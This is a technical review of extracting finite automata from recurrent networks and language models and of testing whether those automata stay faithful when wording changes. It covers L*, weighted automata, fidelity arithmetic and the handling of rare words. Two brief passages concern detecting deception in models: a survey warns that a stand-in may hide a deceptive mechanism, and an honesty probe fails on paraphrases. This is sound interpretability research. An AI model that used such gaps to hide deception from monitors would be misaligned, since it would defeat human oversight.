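# Do finite automata extracted from language models still explain them when the wording changes?

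## Automata as explanations of language models

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A small automaton is easy to understand because a diagram of its states and transitions shows everything it can do. A neural language model also reads text piece by piece, and returns a label, a score or a prediction of the next word, but it does so using millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can follow by inspection. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to extract automata from trained networks, hoping that people could learn how a network behaves by studying the automaton.

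Much of this work concerns recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which carry an internal vector forward from word to word much as an automaton carries its state. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, look back over all the earlier text at each step, so they resemble automata less closely. An automaton explains either kind of network only while it matches the network, and researchers usually check the match on ordinary test sentences. But people phrase the same thought in many ways, misspell words and use slang. An automaton can match a network perfectly on a test set and stop matching it once somebody rewrites the sentences.

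### Three automata and one scored sentence

The simplest machine in this literature is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA). *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) defines it in the standard way as a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ of symbols, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that takes a state and a symbol and returns exactly one next state. The machine accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol.

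A two-state DFA whose symbols are English words can give a crude account of negation. The word "not" switches it from one state to the other, and every other word leaves the state unchanged. If only the start state is accepting, the DFA accepts "the film is good" and rejects "the film is not good". It also accepts "the film isn't good", because "isn't" is a different symbol from "not" and doesn't switch the state.

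Automata are appealing as explanations largely because the states of a DFA have an exact meaning. Two sentence openings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same verdict. Marzouk (2020) explains in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that each state in the smallest DFA for a given set of strings represents one class of equivalent openings. A state therefore records only what can still affect the verdict. This also gives a standard for rewording, so "the film is not" and "the film isn't" should lead to the same state.

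A yes or no is too coarse for a classifier that outputs probabilities. A weighted finite automaton (WFA) gives each string a number. Every word w has its own square table of weights, the transition matrix E(w), whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of moving from state i to state j on reading w. An initial vector I and a final vector F hold one entry per state. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute the score of a sentence w₁w₂…wₙ as

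I · E(w₁) · E(w₂) ⋯ E(wₙ) · F.

Here is a made-up WFA for film reviews, with a "cold" state for text that looks unfavourable so far and a "warm" state for text that looks favourable.

| Word | cold → cold | cold → warm | warm → cold | warm → warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surprisingly | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| decent | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| film | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

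The initial vector is (0.5, 0.5). The final vector is (0.1, 0.9), so a review has a 10% chance of being positive if it ends in the cold state and a 90% chance if it ends in the warm state. In "surprisingly good film", the weight on cold after "surprisingly" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which leaves 0.4 on warm. After "good", the weight on cold is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22, and the weight on warm is 0.78. The word "film" doesn't change the weights. The score is 0.22 × 0.1 + 0.78 × 0.9 = 0.724, so the automaton classifies the review as positive.

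The same score can be written as a sum over every path through the states, which lets us see how much each path contributes. The largest contribution, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.252, comes from the path that starts in the cold state, stays there on "surprisingly" and moves to the warm state on "good".

If "decent" replaces "good", the final weights become 0.58 and 0.42, and the score becomes 0.436, which changes the classification to negative. The definition of a WFA doesn't require synonyms to have similar matrices, so any similarity has to come from the data or from the method used to build the automaton.

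A probabilistic automaton is a WFA whose weights are probabilities of moving between states. The film example is one because the weights leaving a state sum to 1 for each word the machine reads. In automata that generate text, a weight is instead the probability of emitting a particular word and moving to a particular state, and the weights leaving a state, plus the probability of stopping there, sum to 1 over all words together. These generating automata are equivalent to hidden Markov models (HMMs), which move at random between unseen states and emit a visible symbol from each. Marzouk notes that converting in either direction takes only polynomial time.

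### Getting an automaton out of a network, or putting one in

Extraction means building an automaton from a trained network. One approach treats the network as a black box. An algorithm chooses strings, records how the network classifies each one, and constructs an automaton that classifies them the same way.

The other approach groups the network's states or outputs. In the scheme Marzouk describes, the researcher runs many strings through the network, collects the internal vectors and sorts them into clusters, each of which becomes one abstract state of the automaton. The researcher then records which cluster the network enters next for every cluster and symbol. Sometimes the same symbol leads from one cluster to two different ones. A DFA allows only one transition per state and symbol, so the usual remedy is to keep the more frequent one and drop the other. The last step merges states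 that give the same results for every continuation. Wei and colleagues instead apply k-means clustering to the network's outputs, and their weighted automaton can keep both transitions, with their frequencies as weights.

The clusters and transition counts describe what the network did on the sampled sentences, and a majority rule discards the less common behaviour. Uncommon wording is likely to produce uncommon behaviour, so there is reason to expect, even before any measurement, that the automaton will describe the network less accurately on paraphrased text.

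Researchers can also skip extraction and build an automaton into the network. This changes the problem, because the readable automaton then helps produce the model's answer.

The basic measure for an extracted automaton is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the automaton and the network give the same answer. Wei and colleagues call it the consistency rate and count the test sentences for which both machines give the highest score to the same class. Marzouk found no agreed set of evaluation measures in the field as of 2020, partly because researchers extract automata for different purposes. Fidelity under variation is the same share computed on reworded inputs, with both machines given the same reworded sentence. Comparing the automaton's answer on the original with the network's answer on the paraphrase would not measure fidelity.

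### What can vary while the right answer stays put

Here, a change of wording, spelling or style counts as meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer the same. This is looser than strict synonymy. For example, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a rewording of "The man got a discount". In that problem, either sentence makes it more likely that a man at a grocery checkout is smiling. The coupon is new information, but the reasoning and the label stay the same.

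A synonym is the mildest rewording for an automaton because it changes only one symbol, and the rest of the path may stay the same. A paraphrase can also change the number and order of symbols. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) pairs "This text was written by a machine" with "This sentence has been generated artificially", which share only the word "This". An automaton that reads words has to take different transitions for the two sentences and still reach an equivalent state.

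A typo usually produces a symbol that never occurred in the sample. The transition function δ is undefined for words outside the alphabet Σ, so designers add an "unknown" symbol. Every unfamiliar word then has the same effect on the automaton, whether it is a misspelled "terrible" or the name of a village. A network that reads fragments of words can react differently to each. A change of style, such as from formal prose to slang, makes many small substitutions throughout the text.

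Tokenization differs from all of these because a human reader may see no change. Language models read tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and an automaton may use other units. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) handles one such mismatch by splitting the token "cat" into c, a, t so that a character-level DFA can process it. The unit also affects how large an edit looks. One wrong letter changes one symbol for a character automaton and one word for a word automaton, while a model's tokenizer may split the misspelled word into several new tokens.

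### Human and automatic paraphrases

Testing whether an automaton still matches its language model when the wording changes takes thousands of reworded sentences, and the easy way to get them is to have a language model write them. The evidence suggests, with exceptions, that these paraphrases are easier for models than the ones people write.

Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems, and 7,295 automatic ones from GPT-3 and a dedicated paraphrasing system. An author checked both sets by hand. The researchers measured the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If a model answers a share θ of a problem's wordings correctly, this probability is θ² + (1 − θ)², which is then averaged over all problems. A model with 80% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.68, if it fails a fifth of the wordings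 of every problem, to 1, if it fails every wording of a fifth of the problems.

RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, was more consistent on automatic paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four datasets. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. On one dataset, the word-level distance was 35.3 for people and 25.0 for machines. This was partly because the human writers saw the whole problem, while the generators saw only the sentence they had to rewrite. The problems in the fourth dataset have no premise, so people had less context to draw on, and the researchers give this as the reason the pattern broke there. Predictability may also help explain why RoBERTa was more consistent on automatic paraphrases. Paraphrasing models tend to produce common word sequences, and *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) found that rephrasings by the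 model LLaMA had much lower perplexity than the original texts, meaning that a language model could predict them more easily.

Later models show a weaker version of the gap. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to write new questions and edited passages for CondaQA, a reading test about negation. They then counted how often a model answered correctly on both a passage and its paraphrase. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 65.5% on the human material and 78.6% on the generated material. GPT-4o scored about the same on both (70.9% and 71.4%), and Llama-3.3 scored slightly higher on the human material (78.2% against 76.8%). The two sets also had different questions, so the gap is not purely due to wording. Some of it may also be due to noise in the human data, since researchers recruited as judges rated 64.5% of the human paraphrases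 valid, against 77.4% of the generated ones.

However, ChatGPT's paraphrases can be more varied than people's. In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) repeated an earlier crowdsourcing study of banking questions with ChatGPT in place of the workers. ChatGPT's paraphrases contained 1,218 different words, compared with 946 in the workers', and their sentence structures varied more. But ChatGPT avoided slang and ungrammatical forms, and about one paraphrase in twenty was oddly phrased, usually in very formal language. In free writing, model text is also more uniform in style than human text. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared essays on the same topics and measured an average stylistic distance of 0.348 between human essays and 0.089 between model essays, with almost no difference in variety of meaning. *LLMs and the Homogenization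 of Teaching* (2026) likewise found that six models wrote more uniform mathematics problems and essay feedback than people did.

Machine-made paraphrases are therefore an easier test, and an automaton that matches its network on them may still fail on slang, broken grammar and rewordings that depend on context.

### Three questions, and a hundred sentences

Rewording a sentence raises three separate questions: whether the network still gives the same answer, whether the automaton does, and whether the two still agree. Studies often answer only one of these and leave readers to assume the rest.

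There is good recent evidence about the network alone. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put paraphrased questions to 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with random sampling switched off. Overall accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, got 16.9% of one set of factual questions right both in the original wording and by majority vote over the different wordings. Yet the two results differed on 23% of the questions, because gains and losses cancelled out in the total. Larger models were more consistent, with GPT-4.1 showing a mismatch of about 3% on school mathematics.

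These figures probably understate the problem. Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if an automatic check found that it and the original implied each other, and they call the result a conservative lower bound on real variation. Srikanth and colleagues had tried such a check on their own data but dropped it as too strict. The number of paraphrases also matters, since *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more distinct answers to a question with each added paraphrase, up to five.

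Because rewording changes some of the network's answers, a faithful automaton has to change its answers to match. Suppose a network and an automaton agree on all 100 sentences of a test set. If we reword every sentence without changing its meaning, the network changes its answer on 20 of them and the automaton on 5. At best, the automaton's five changes fall on sentences where the network changed too, and match the network's new answers, which leaves 15 disagreements. At worst, they fall on other sentences, and there are 25. Fidelity therefore drops from 100% on the original sentences to between 75% and 85% on the reworded ones.

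When the wording changed, the automaton kept 95 answers and the network kept 80. The automaton therefore looks excellent as a classifier, but it explains the network less well than an automaton that changed the same 20 answers in the same way as the network, which would have kept a fidelity of 100%. Anyone who relied on the more stable automaton to predict the network's answers would be wrong about at least 15 sentences and would underestimate how much the wording mattered.

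The arithmetic also works when the network and the automaton disagreed on some of the original sentences. Each sentence on which the network changes its answer must involve an old disagreement, a change by the automaton or a new disagreement. So if the network changes n answers, the automaton changes a, and they disagreed on d originals, they disagree on at least n − a − d reworded sentences. With d = 10 in the example, this minimum drops from 15 to 5. Two machines that change the same number of answers can still disagree: if each changes 20 after perfect agreement, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40 reworded sentences. Separate robustness scores for the network and the automaton therefore only bound fidelity under variation, sometimes very loosely, and measuring it requires running both on the same reworded text and comparing their answers.

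Simplified stand-ins have performed both worse and better than the networks they represent. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match nested brackets, then simplified the models' attention, the mechanism by which a transformer chooses which earlier symbols to use. One simplification grouped internal vectors into clusters, as automaton extraction does. Another reduced them to a few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the simplified model still made nearly the same predictions as the full model on familiar bracket patterns, but it deviated considerably on unfamiliar patterns, where the full model stayed almost perfect. A third simplification, which forced attention onto a single earlier symbol, did slightly better than the full model on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.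 Like the steady automaton in the example, though on a small scale, it hides its model's failures. The experiments used brackets and computer code, so they support the general worry but provide little evidence of how large the effect is for paraphrase.

Another kind of description has failed when tested on paraphrases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for a single direction in a model's internal vectors that separates honest from dishonest answering. It measured the separation by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the original wording of the questions, the AUC was at least 0.9997 in every model tested, but on paraphrases it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. A direction is much simpler than an automaton, so this is only weak evidence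 about automata, but it shows that a description can score almost perfectly on the original wording and little better than guessing on paraphrases.

### A readable size, and states with a counterpart

An automaton that agrees perfectly with a language model is still not a good explanation if nobody can read it. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) argues that training a stand-in model to copy a network's outputs favours faithfulness, but that a stand-in that is too complex may not give a plausible explanation. This problem is acute for natural language because a WFA needs a matrix for every word. One of the news datasets that Wei and colleagues use has a vocabulary of 20,317 words, so a WFA with 40 states has 1,600 weights per word and about 32.5 million in total. Wei and colleagues describe such transition rules as hard to grasp, and add another layer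 of explanation.

An automaton can also need too many states to be readable. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) notes that a grammar with nested phrases, rewritten as a finite automaton, needs exponentially more states as the nesting deepens. For example, the bracket language of Friedman and colleagues has 20 kinds of bracket and nests up to ten deep. A DFA for it needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets, roughly eleven trillion in all, yet two transformer layers learned to close the brackets correctly. An exact automaton for such a task is too large to be useful to a reader. A readable one has to leave something out, and what it leaves out may matter once the wording changes.

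The states should also correspond to something in the network. Michalenko and colleagues tested this on about 500 artificial languages for which they knew the smallest correct DFA. They trained an RNN on each language and tried to decode the DFA's current state from the network's internal vector. Accuracy was not very high and fell as the DFA grew, and more elaborate decoders did no better than simple ones. Merging a few DFA states into "superstates" improved accuracy by more than random merging would. In one case the network treated two states of a six-state DFA as one. A network can thus solve the same task as an automaton while distinguishing fewer states internally.

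If the automaton's states have no counterpart in the network, its diagram may show a mechanism that the network lacks, or omit one that it has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, warns that a stand-in for a model can produce the same output by a different computation, so a researcher who finds no deceptive mechanism in the stand-in cannot conclude that the model has none. The survey suggests treating the stand-in as a causal claim about the model. To test such a claim for an automaton, a researcher would replace the network's internal state halfway through a sentence with one from another sentence, and check whether the answer changes as the automaton's arrows predict. An automaton learned only from the network's answers still needs this test, however many answers were collected.

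## Automata learned by querying a recurrent network

An automaton that gave the same answer as a network on every string of words would also match it on any paraphrase that used words from the automaton's alphabet, so there would be no need to test it on paraphrases. The L* algorithm, from Angluin's (1987) *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, finds such an automaton whenever one exists, provided its queries are answered correctly. A trained network can answer only some of these queries, so researchers who apply L* to networks have to approximate the answers to the rest.

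### How L* works

L* learns a DFA by sending a "teacher" two kinds of query. In a membership query, L* submits a string and the teacher replies whether the DFA should accept it. In an equivalence query, L* submits a complete DFA, and the teacher either approves it or returns a counterexample, a string the DFA classifies wrongly.

The answers go into an observation table, which Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020) describe in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*. Each row stands for the beginning of a string, each column stands for a continuation, and each entry records whether the teacher accepts the two joined together. Beginnings with identical rows become one state because no continuation tried so far distinguishes them.

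Before L* can draw the transitions, the table must be closed and consistent. It is closed if adding any single word to an opening that represents a state produces an opening whose row matches that of an existing state. It is consistent if any two openings with identical rows still have identical rows after we add the same word to both.

Suppose that a toy classifier knows only the words "not" and "good", and rejects a text if "not" comes directly before "good" anywhere in it. L* starts with the empty text as its only opening and its only continuation. The classifier accepts the empty text, "not" and "good", so L* proposes a DFA with one state that accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample "not good". L* adds "not" and "not good" to the openings, and the table is now inconsistent: the empty text and "not" have identical rows, but adding "good" to each produces different answers.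 L* therefore adds "good" as a second continuation, which gives this table (1 means accept):

| Opening | followed by nothing | followed by "good" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 |
| not | 1 | 0 |
| not good | 0 | 0 |
| good | 1 | 1 |
| not not | 1 | 0 |
| not good not | 0 | 0 |
| not good good | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows differ, so the DFA has three states. The other four rows are for one-word extensions of the openings in the first three. Each matches one of the first three rows, so the table is closed and shows where every transition leads. For example, "not not" has the same row as "not", so a second "not" leaves the DFA in the same state. This DFA is correct, and the teacher approves it.

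L* makes no assumptions about which words resemble each other. If the vocabulary also contained "isn't", L* would append "isn't" to the opening that represents each state, and the classifier's answers would determine whether "isn't" leads to the same state as "not". An automaton built from sampled sentences has no information about where words missing from the sample lead.

### A network as the teacher

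Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) use a trained recurrent network as the teacher. They first published the method in 2018, and their fullest account is *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*. The program answers a membership query by simply running the string through the network. Equivalence queries are hard to answer because the network's internal vectors can take infinitely many values, so no program can compare them all with the states of the DFA.

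The solution of Weiss and colleagues is to build a second, rougher automaton, which divides the space of internal vectors into regions and treats each region as one state. The program follows the same strings through the network, the rough automaton and the DFA that L* has proposed, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the DFA classify a string differently. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to revise the DFA.
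- Two strings end in the same region but in different states of the DFA. L* proposes only minimal DFAs, so some continuation must separate those two states. The program adds this continuation to both strings and runs them through the network. If the DFA misclassifies either one, L* has a new counterexample. If the DFA is right about both, the region was too coarse, and the program splits it in two.

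The search ends when the two automata agree or the time runs out.

Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network, and early in the search it can be badly misleading. They normally split the space into many regions at the start and add some extra test strings. When they did neither, the method usually returned DFAs with about two states for languages that needed five or ten, and those DFAs agreed with the networks on only 54% to 75% of strings.

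With the precautions, the method worked very well on small artificial languages. Weiss and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five letters, and trained 180 networks on them. When a network had learned its language perfectly, the extracted DFA agreed with it on every string tested, including random strings of 1,000 letters, ten times as long as the longest training strings.

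They also tried k-means clustering of the internal vectors on the same networks. For LSTMs, one of the two common kinds of RNN, average agreement ranged from 65% to 98% with clustering and from 88% to 100% with L*. For GRUs, the other kind, the gap was much smaller. The results on long strings show that a DFA can keep matching a network far outside its training data. But these strings are random letters, and none is a rewording of another.

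### Simple rules, tangled automata

L* always proposes the smallest DFA that fits the answers so far, so the DFA grows only when the network's behaviour requires it. If a network trained on a simple rule yields a large DFA, it has probably learned something other than that rule.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM network to recognise simple email addresses, made up of a name, an "@", a domain and an ending such as ".com" or ".net". A DFA with about a dozen states can check this format. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Yet the extraction showed that the network also accepts "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an "@". Each string took under four seconds of searching to find.

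After about three minutes, L* produced a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. It did not finish the next revision within the time limit. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned. The attempt failed to explain the network, but it revealed errors that 42,000 labelled strings had not exposed. A random search with the same time limit found no counterexample beyond a sample address that the researchers had supplied.

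The errors were found because every counterexample is a string on which the network and the proposed DFA disagree, and someone who knows the intended rule can see which of the two is wrong. In another experiment, a GRU network trained to recognise balanced parentheses classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The successive DFAs were simple chains of states that handled deeper and deeper nesting, up to eight levels. Then the search returned an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The next DFA was more complicated and no longer described balanced parentheses to any depth.

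The experiment closest to rewording used three kinds of bracket and the neutral letters a, b and c, which can appear anywhere without affecting whether the brackets balance. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU network to predict the next symbol. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave each of its symbols, and the stop at the end, a probability of at least 1%. After one counterexample, the DFA grew from 26 states to 47. Both the larger DFA and the network accept "[([a]])", whose brackets don't match. The first mistake on this string appears to happen at the neutral letter, which changes the DFA's state when it shouldn't.

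Adding a neutral letter is a simple way to change a string without changing its meaning. The smaller DFA is easier to read and closer to the rule, but it misses a case where the network reacts to a letter it should ignore. The tangled DFA captures that case, so it explains the network better there. Weiss and colleagues did not measure how often neutral letters change the network's answer, or how often the DFA's answer changes with it.

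Film reviews have no formal rule to check against, so a person would have to read each counterexample and decide whether the network or the DFA is wrong. Networks trained on real text also make many mistakes, and imperfect networks are hard to extract from even when the alphabet is tiny. For languages with ten states and ten letters, Weiss and colleagues extracted DFAs from networks with average accuracies of 74% to 79%:

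| Time limit | Average states in the DFA | Average agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 113 to 141 | 76% to 86% |
| 1,000 seconds | 728 to 830 | 81% to 90% |

Twenty times as much computing time raised agreement by only a few percentage points, and it produced automata that nobody could read.

### Why a large vocabulary stops the method

A closed table needs a row for every state extended by every input symbol. With ten states, the 38 characters of the email task require 380 such rows, and a vocabulary of 20,995 words requires 209,950. The table also needs at least four columns, because three columns of zeros and ones can distinguish only eight states. For the 20,995-word vocabulary, that makes about 840,000 entries, nearly all of which require a separate run of the network.

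Fast hardware could process that many short texts, but ten states is optimistic. If a network for film reviews needed 800 states, as the imperfect networks above did, the table would have almost 17 million one-word extensions. Each counterexample can add states, and each new state adds 20,995 extensions.

In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried the method on real text to compare it with their own probabilistic automata. They allowed 400 seconds per network, the limit Weiss and colleagues had used for their harder cases. On artificial languages with 2 or 28 symbols, the extracted DFAs agreed with the networks on at least 90% of test strings. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and from IMDB, the method timed out for both LSTM and GRU networks.

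Dong and colleagues attribute the timeouts to the size of the vocabularies, which they give as 20,995 words for Rotten Tomatoes and 388,441 for IMDB. The IMDB figure can't be right for the reviews they trained on, because 3,730 reviews of at most 50 words contain at most 186,500 words in total. But even the Rotten Tomatoes vocabulary is large enough to cause timeouts. Because of the timeouts, there was no fidelity figure for the original reviews to compare with fidelity on reworded ones.

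Rewording makes the vocabulary problem worse. To match the network on rare synonyms, slang and misspellings, the automaton needs all of them in its alphabet. Researchers could shrink the table by merging synonyms into one symbol, but the automaton would then treat them alike even where the network doesn't. Using letters as symbols would cut the alphabet to a few dozen, but the automaton would then need many extra states to keep track of half-finished words.

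### Learning probabilities and scores

The original L* handles only yes-or-no answers. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts it to networks that predict the next symbol. A network rarely gives exactly the same probabilities after two different openings, so this version treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance, usually 0.1. The tolerance keeps the automaton small, but the automaton can then fail to reflect a modest shift in the network's predictions, such as a synonym might cause.

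The method recovered the exact structure of three artificial languages with four to nine states. It did much worse on more complex data. On a competition data set with 60 symbols, the extracted automaton had 5,000 states, and its most likely next symbol differed from the network's in 59% of predictions. A simple table of which symbols tend to follow the previous four differed from the network in only 29%. Weiss and colleagues conclude that such tables still have a strong advantage on natural language. When Dong and colleagues tried this version on their film reviews, it failed on both sets.

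Okudono and colleagues extract a weighted finite automaton (WFA) from a network that outputs a score. They use regression to estimate how the network's internal vectors correspond to the weights on the WFA's states, which helps them find strings on which the WFA and the network are likely to disagree. Their WFAs approximated the networks' scores closely, but the alphabets had only 4 to 15 symbols, and extraction with 15 symbols often took more than two hours.

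One of their experiments points to a further difficulty with real text. When they trained some networks on strings that lacked certain patterns, a narrower search for counterexamples produced more accurate automata. They suggest that the networks behave unpredictably on patterns missing from the training data, so counterexamples containing those patterns can make the automaton worse. Most strings of English words are gibberish that no paraphrase would contain, yet L* is designed to match the network on those strings too. Okudono and colleagues propose restricting the search to a fixed set of plausible strings, which for this purpose would have to include the rewordings.

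### What L* does with noise

A network that has almost learned a rule behaves like the rule with some errors added. An algorithm that learns from such a network might reproduce the errors or filter them out. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, using random DFAs instead of networks. They added noise to a clean DFA's answers, then used a more efficient variant of L* to learn a new DFA from this noisy source. Repeating a query always produced the same answer, as with a deterministic network. They then estimated how often the noisy source and the learned DFA each disagreed with the clean DFA on random strings averaging 99 letters.

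They tested four kinds of noise:

| Noise | Was the learned DFA closer to the clean DFA than the noisy source was? |
|---|---|
| The source gives the wrong answer for a random share of strings | Yes, if the share is below roughly 0.25% |
| The source replaces random letters before classifying the string | Yes, if this changes the answer for less than about 0.2% of strings |
| The source also accepts any string for which a running count ends at zero or below | No, at any noise level |
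| After one forbidden opening, the source accepts a random half of all continuations | Not measured; the learned DFA was somewhat closer to one that rejects all of them than to one that accepts all |

The effect of random wrong answers depended sharply on how frequent they were. When the source was wrong on 0.1% of strings, the learned DFA disagreed with the clean DFA on only 0.006%. When the source was wrong on 1%, they disagreed on 12.6%, so the learned DFA was far less accurate than its source.

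Scattered errors have no pattern for a DFA to learn, and if they are rare enough, the algorithm does not learn them. Ye and colleagues support this explanation with a proof that random wrong answers almost certainly produce a set of strings that no computer program can list. But the running count is a rule, and the algorithm learned part of it. The learned DFA ended up closer to the noisy source than to the clean DFA.

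Filtering out noise helps recover the clean rule, but it makes the learned DFA less faithful to its source. In the experiment with 0.1% wrong answers, the DFA disagreed with the noisy source on 0.103% of strings, so it reproduced almost none of the source's errors.

Random label noise also differs from paraphrasing, which changes the string but keeps its meaning. Label noise changes only the answer, at random, whereas the effect of a paraphrase on the network's answer depends on the particular words. The noise that replaces letters looks more like rewording, but the new letters are random, so the correct answer can change too.

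If a network misreads "isn't" wherever it occurs, its errors follow a rule, as they do with the running count. By analogy, L* would be more likely to learn such errors than to filter them out, which would help the automaton stay faithful to the network when the wording changes. This is a guess, because Ye and colleagues used neither text nor neural networks and leave recurrent networks to future work.

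## Rare words and synonyms in a classifier of news and comments

L* fails on a vocabulary of 20,000 words because it has to try every word in every state. Counting takes much less computation. A program runs the network on a collection of ordinary sentences, records how the output changes at each word, and turns the counts into a WFA. Wei and colleagues extracted automata from two text classifiers this way, one in about a minute and a half and the other in about five minutes. But most words appear only a few times in any collection, so the counts provide little evidence about them, and paraphrases often introduce such words.

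Both classifiers are LSTM networks. One sorts news titles into seven topics, including Health, Sport and Business. Wei and colleagues trained it on 20,000 titles, and it classifies 81% of 8,000 test titles correctly. The other labels comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or non-toxic. It is about 90% accurate on a collection in which half the comments are toxic.

### States made of predictions

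An LSTM can make a prediction after every word. For a news title, each prediction is a set of seven probabilities. Wei and colleagues collected the predictions after each word of every training sentence and sorted them with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. They used 40 groups for news and 20 for comments. Each group becomes an abstract state, and the group's average prediction becomes the state's entry in the final vector. A state therefore has a readable meaning, such as "probably Health, possibly US news".

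Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already built a similar automaton for news titles, and they give an example of how to read one. Their automaton has 42 states, which is also the number of ways to choose a most likely and a second most likely topic out of seven. Three of the states matter most for the title "recipes for health roasted leeks":

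| State | Most likely topics |
|---|---|
| A | US 47%, Business 30% |
| B | US 40%, Business 29%, Health 25% |
| C | Health 94%, Business 3% |

After "recipes for", 89% of the weight is on A. The matrix for "health" sends 56% of A's weight to B and 42% to C, sends 83% of B's weight to C, and leaves all of C's weight on C. After "health", 54% of the weight is on B and 44% is on C, so the probability of the topic Health is about 55%. If the title said "wellness" instead, the automaton would use a different matrix, and the result would depend on how often "wellness" occurred in the sample.

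Grouping openings by prediction loses information, because two openings share a state if the network makes similar predictions for them, even if its predictions would differ after the next word. For instance, a film-review classifier may give positive and negative similar probabilities after both "not" and "very". The two openings can then share a state, although adding "good" should make the first negative and the second positive.

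### Half the vocabulary occurs about twice or less

For each word σ, the program keeps a table of counts T(σ). The entry in row i and column j is the number of times the network moved from state i to state j on reading σ. Dividing each entry by the total of its row gives the transition matrix:

E(σ)[i, j] = T(σ)[i, j] / Σₖ T(σ)[i, k].

If the network never read σ in state i, the total is zero and the formula is undefined. Wei and colleagues call this a missing row. Missing rows are unusual in artificial languages, where a few symbols occur repeatedly, but a short calculation shows that they are the norm in English.

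The calculation uses Zipf's law, a rough regularity in which the second most common word of a collection occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. If the collection has N words in total and m different words, the i-th most common word occurs about

t(i) ≈ N / (i · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m))

times. The sum in the brackets is close to ln m, the natural logarithm of m. The median word has rank i = m/2, so it occurs about

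t(m/2) ≈ 2N / (m · ln m)

times. The news collection has N = 205,927 and m = 20,317. Since ln m is about 9.92, the median word occurs about 411,854 / 201,500 ≈ 2 times.

A word that occurs twice can fill at most two of its 40 rows, so at least 38 are missing. By the same estimate, only about 500 of the 20,317 words occur 40 times or more, so every other word must have at least one missing row.

### Borrowing from other words or other states

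The simplest option is to leave a missing row at zero. Any weight on that state then disappears when the automaton reads the word. If this happens on every path through the states, the automaton scores every class zero. Wei and colleagues found that it did so for most sentences, even though none had been reworded. Ordinary text already contains many combinations of word and state that the sample lacks.

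Another option is to spread the weight evenly over all the states, as Weiss and colleagues did for artificial languages. The automaton can then continue, but the weight carries no information about the new word or anything before it.

Zhang, Du and colleagues borrow the row from a similar word. Their program compares the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, with the embeddings of all the words that the network did read in that state, and copies the row of the closest one. For example, they expect "good" and "great" to have similar effects at the end of "this film is…". Compared with even spreading, borrowing raised fidelity from 50% to 77% on news and from 77% to 86% on toxic comments. It was also slower, taking 256 seconds on news instead of 8.

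The synonym method assumes that the network treats a word like its closest synonym, which is part of what a test on reworded text should check. If "great" never occurred in some state and "good" is its closest neighbour there, the automaton treats the two words identically in that state. The network uses the embedding of "great" itself, so it may respond differently. When people substitute synonyms, an automaton with borrowed rows may therefore change its answers less often than the network does, which would lower its fidelity.

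Wei and colleagues borrow from other states instead. They assume that a word has similar effects in states with similar predictions, and that many words have no effect at all. In a missing row i, the weight of moving to state j is

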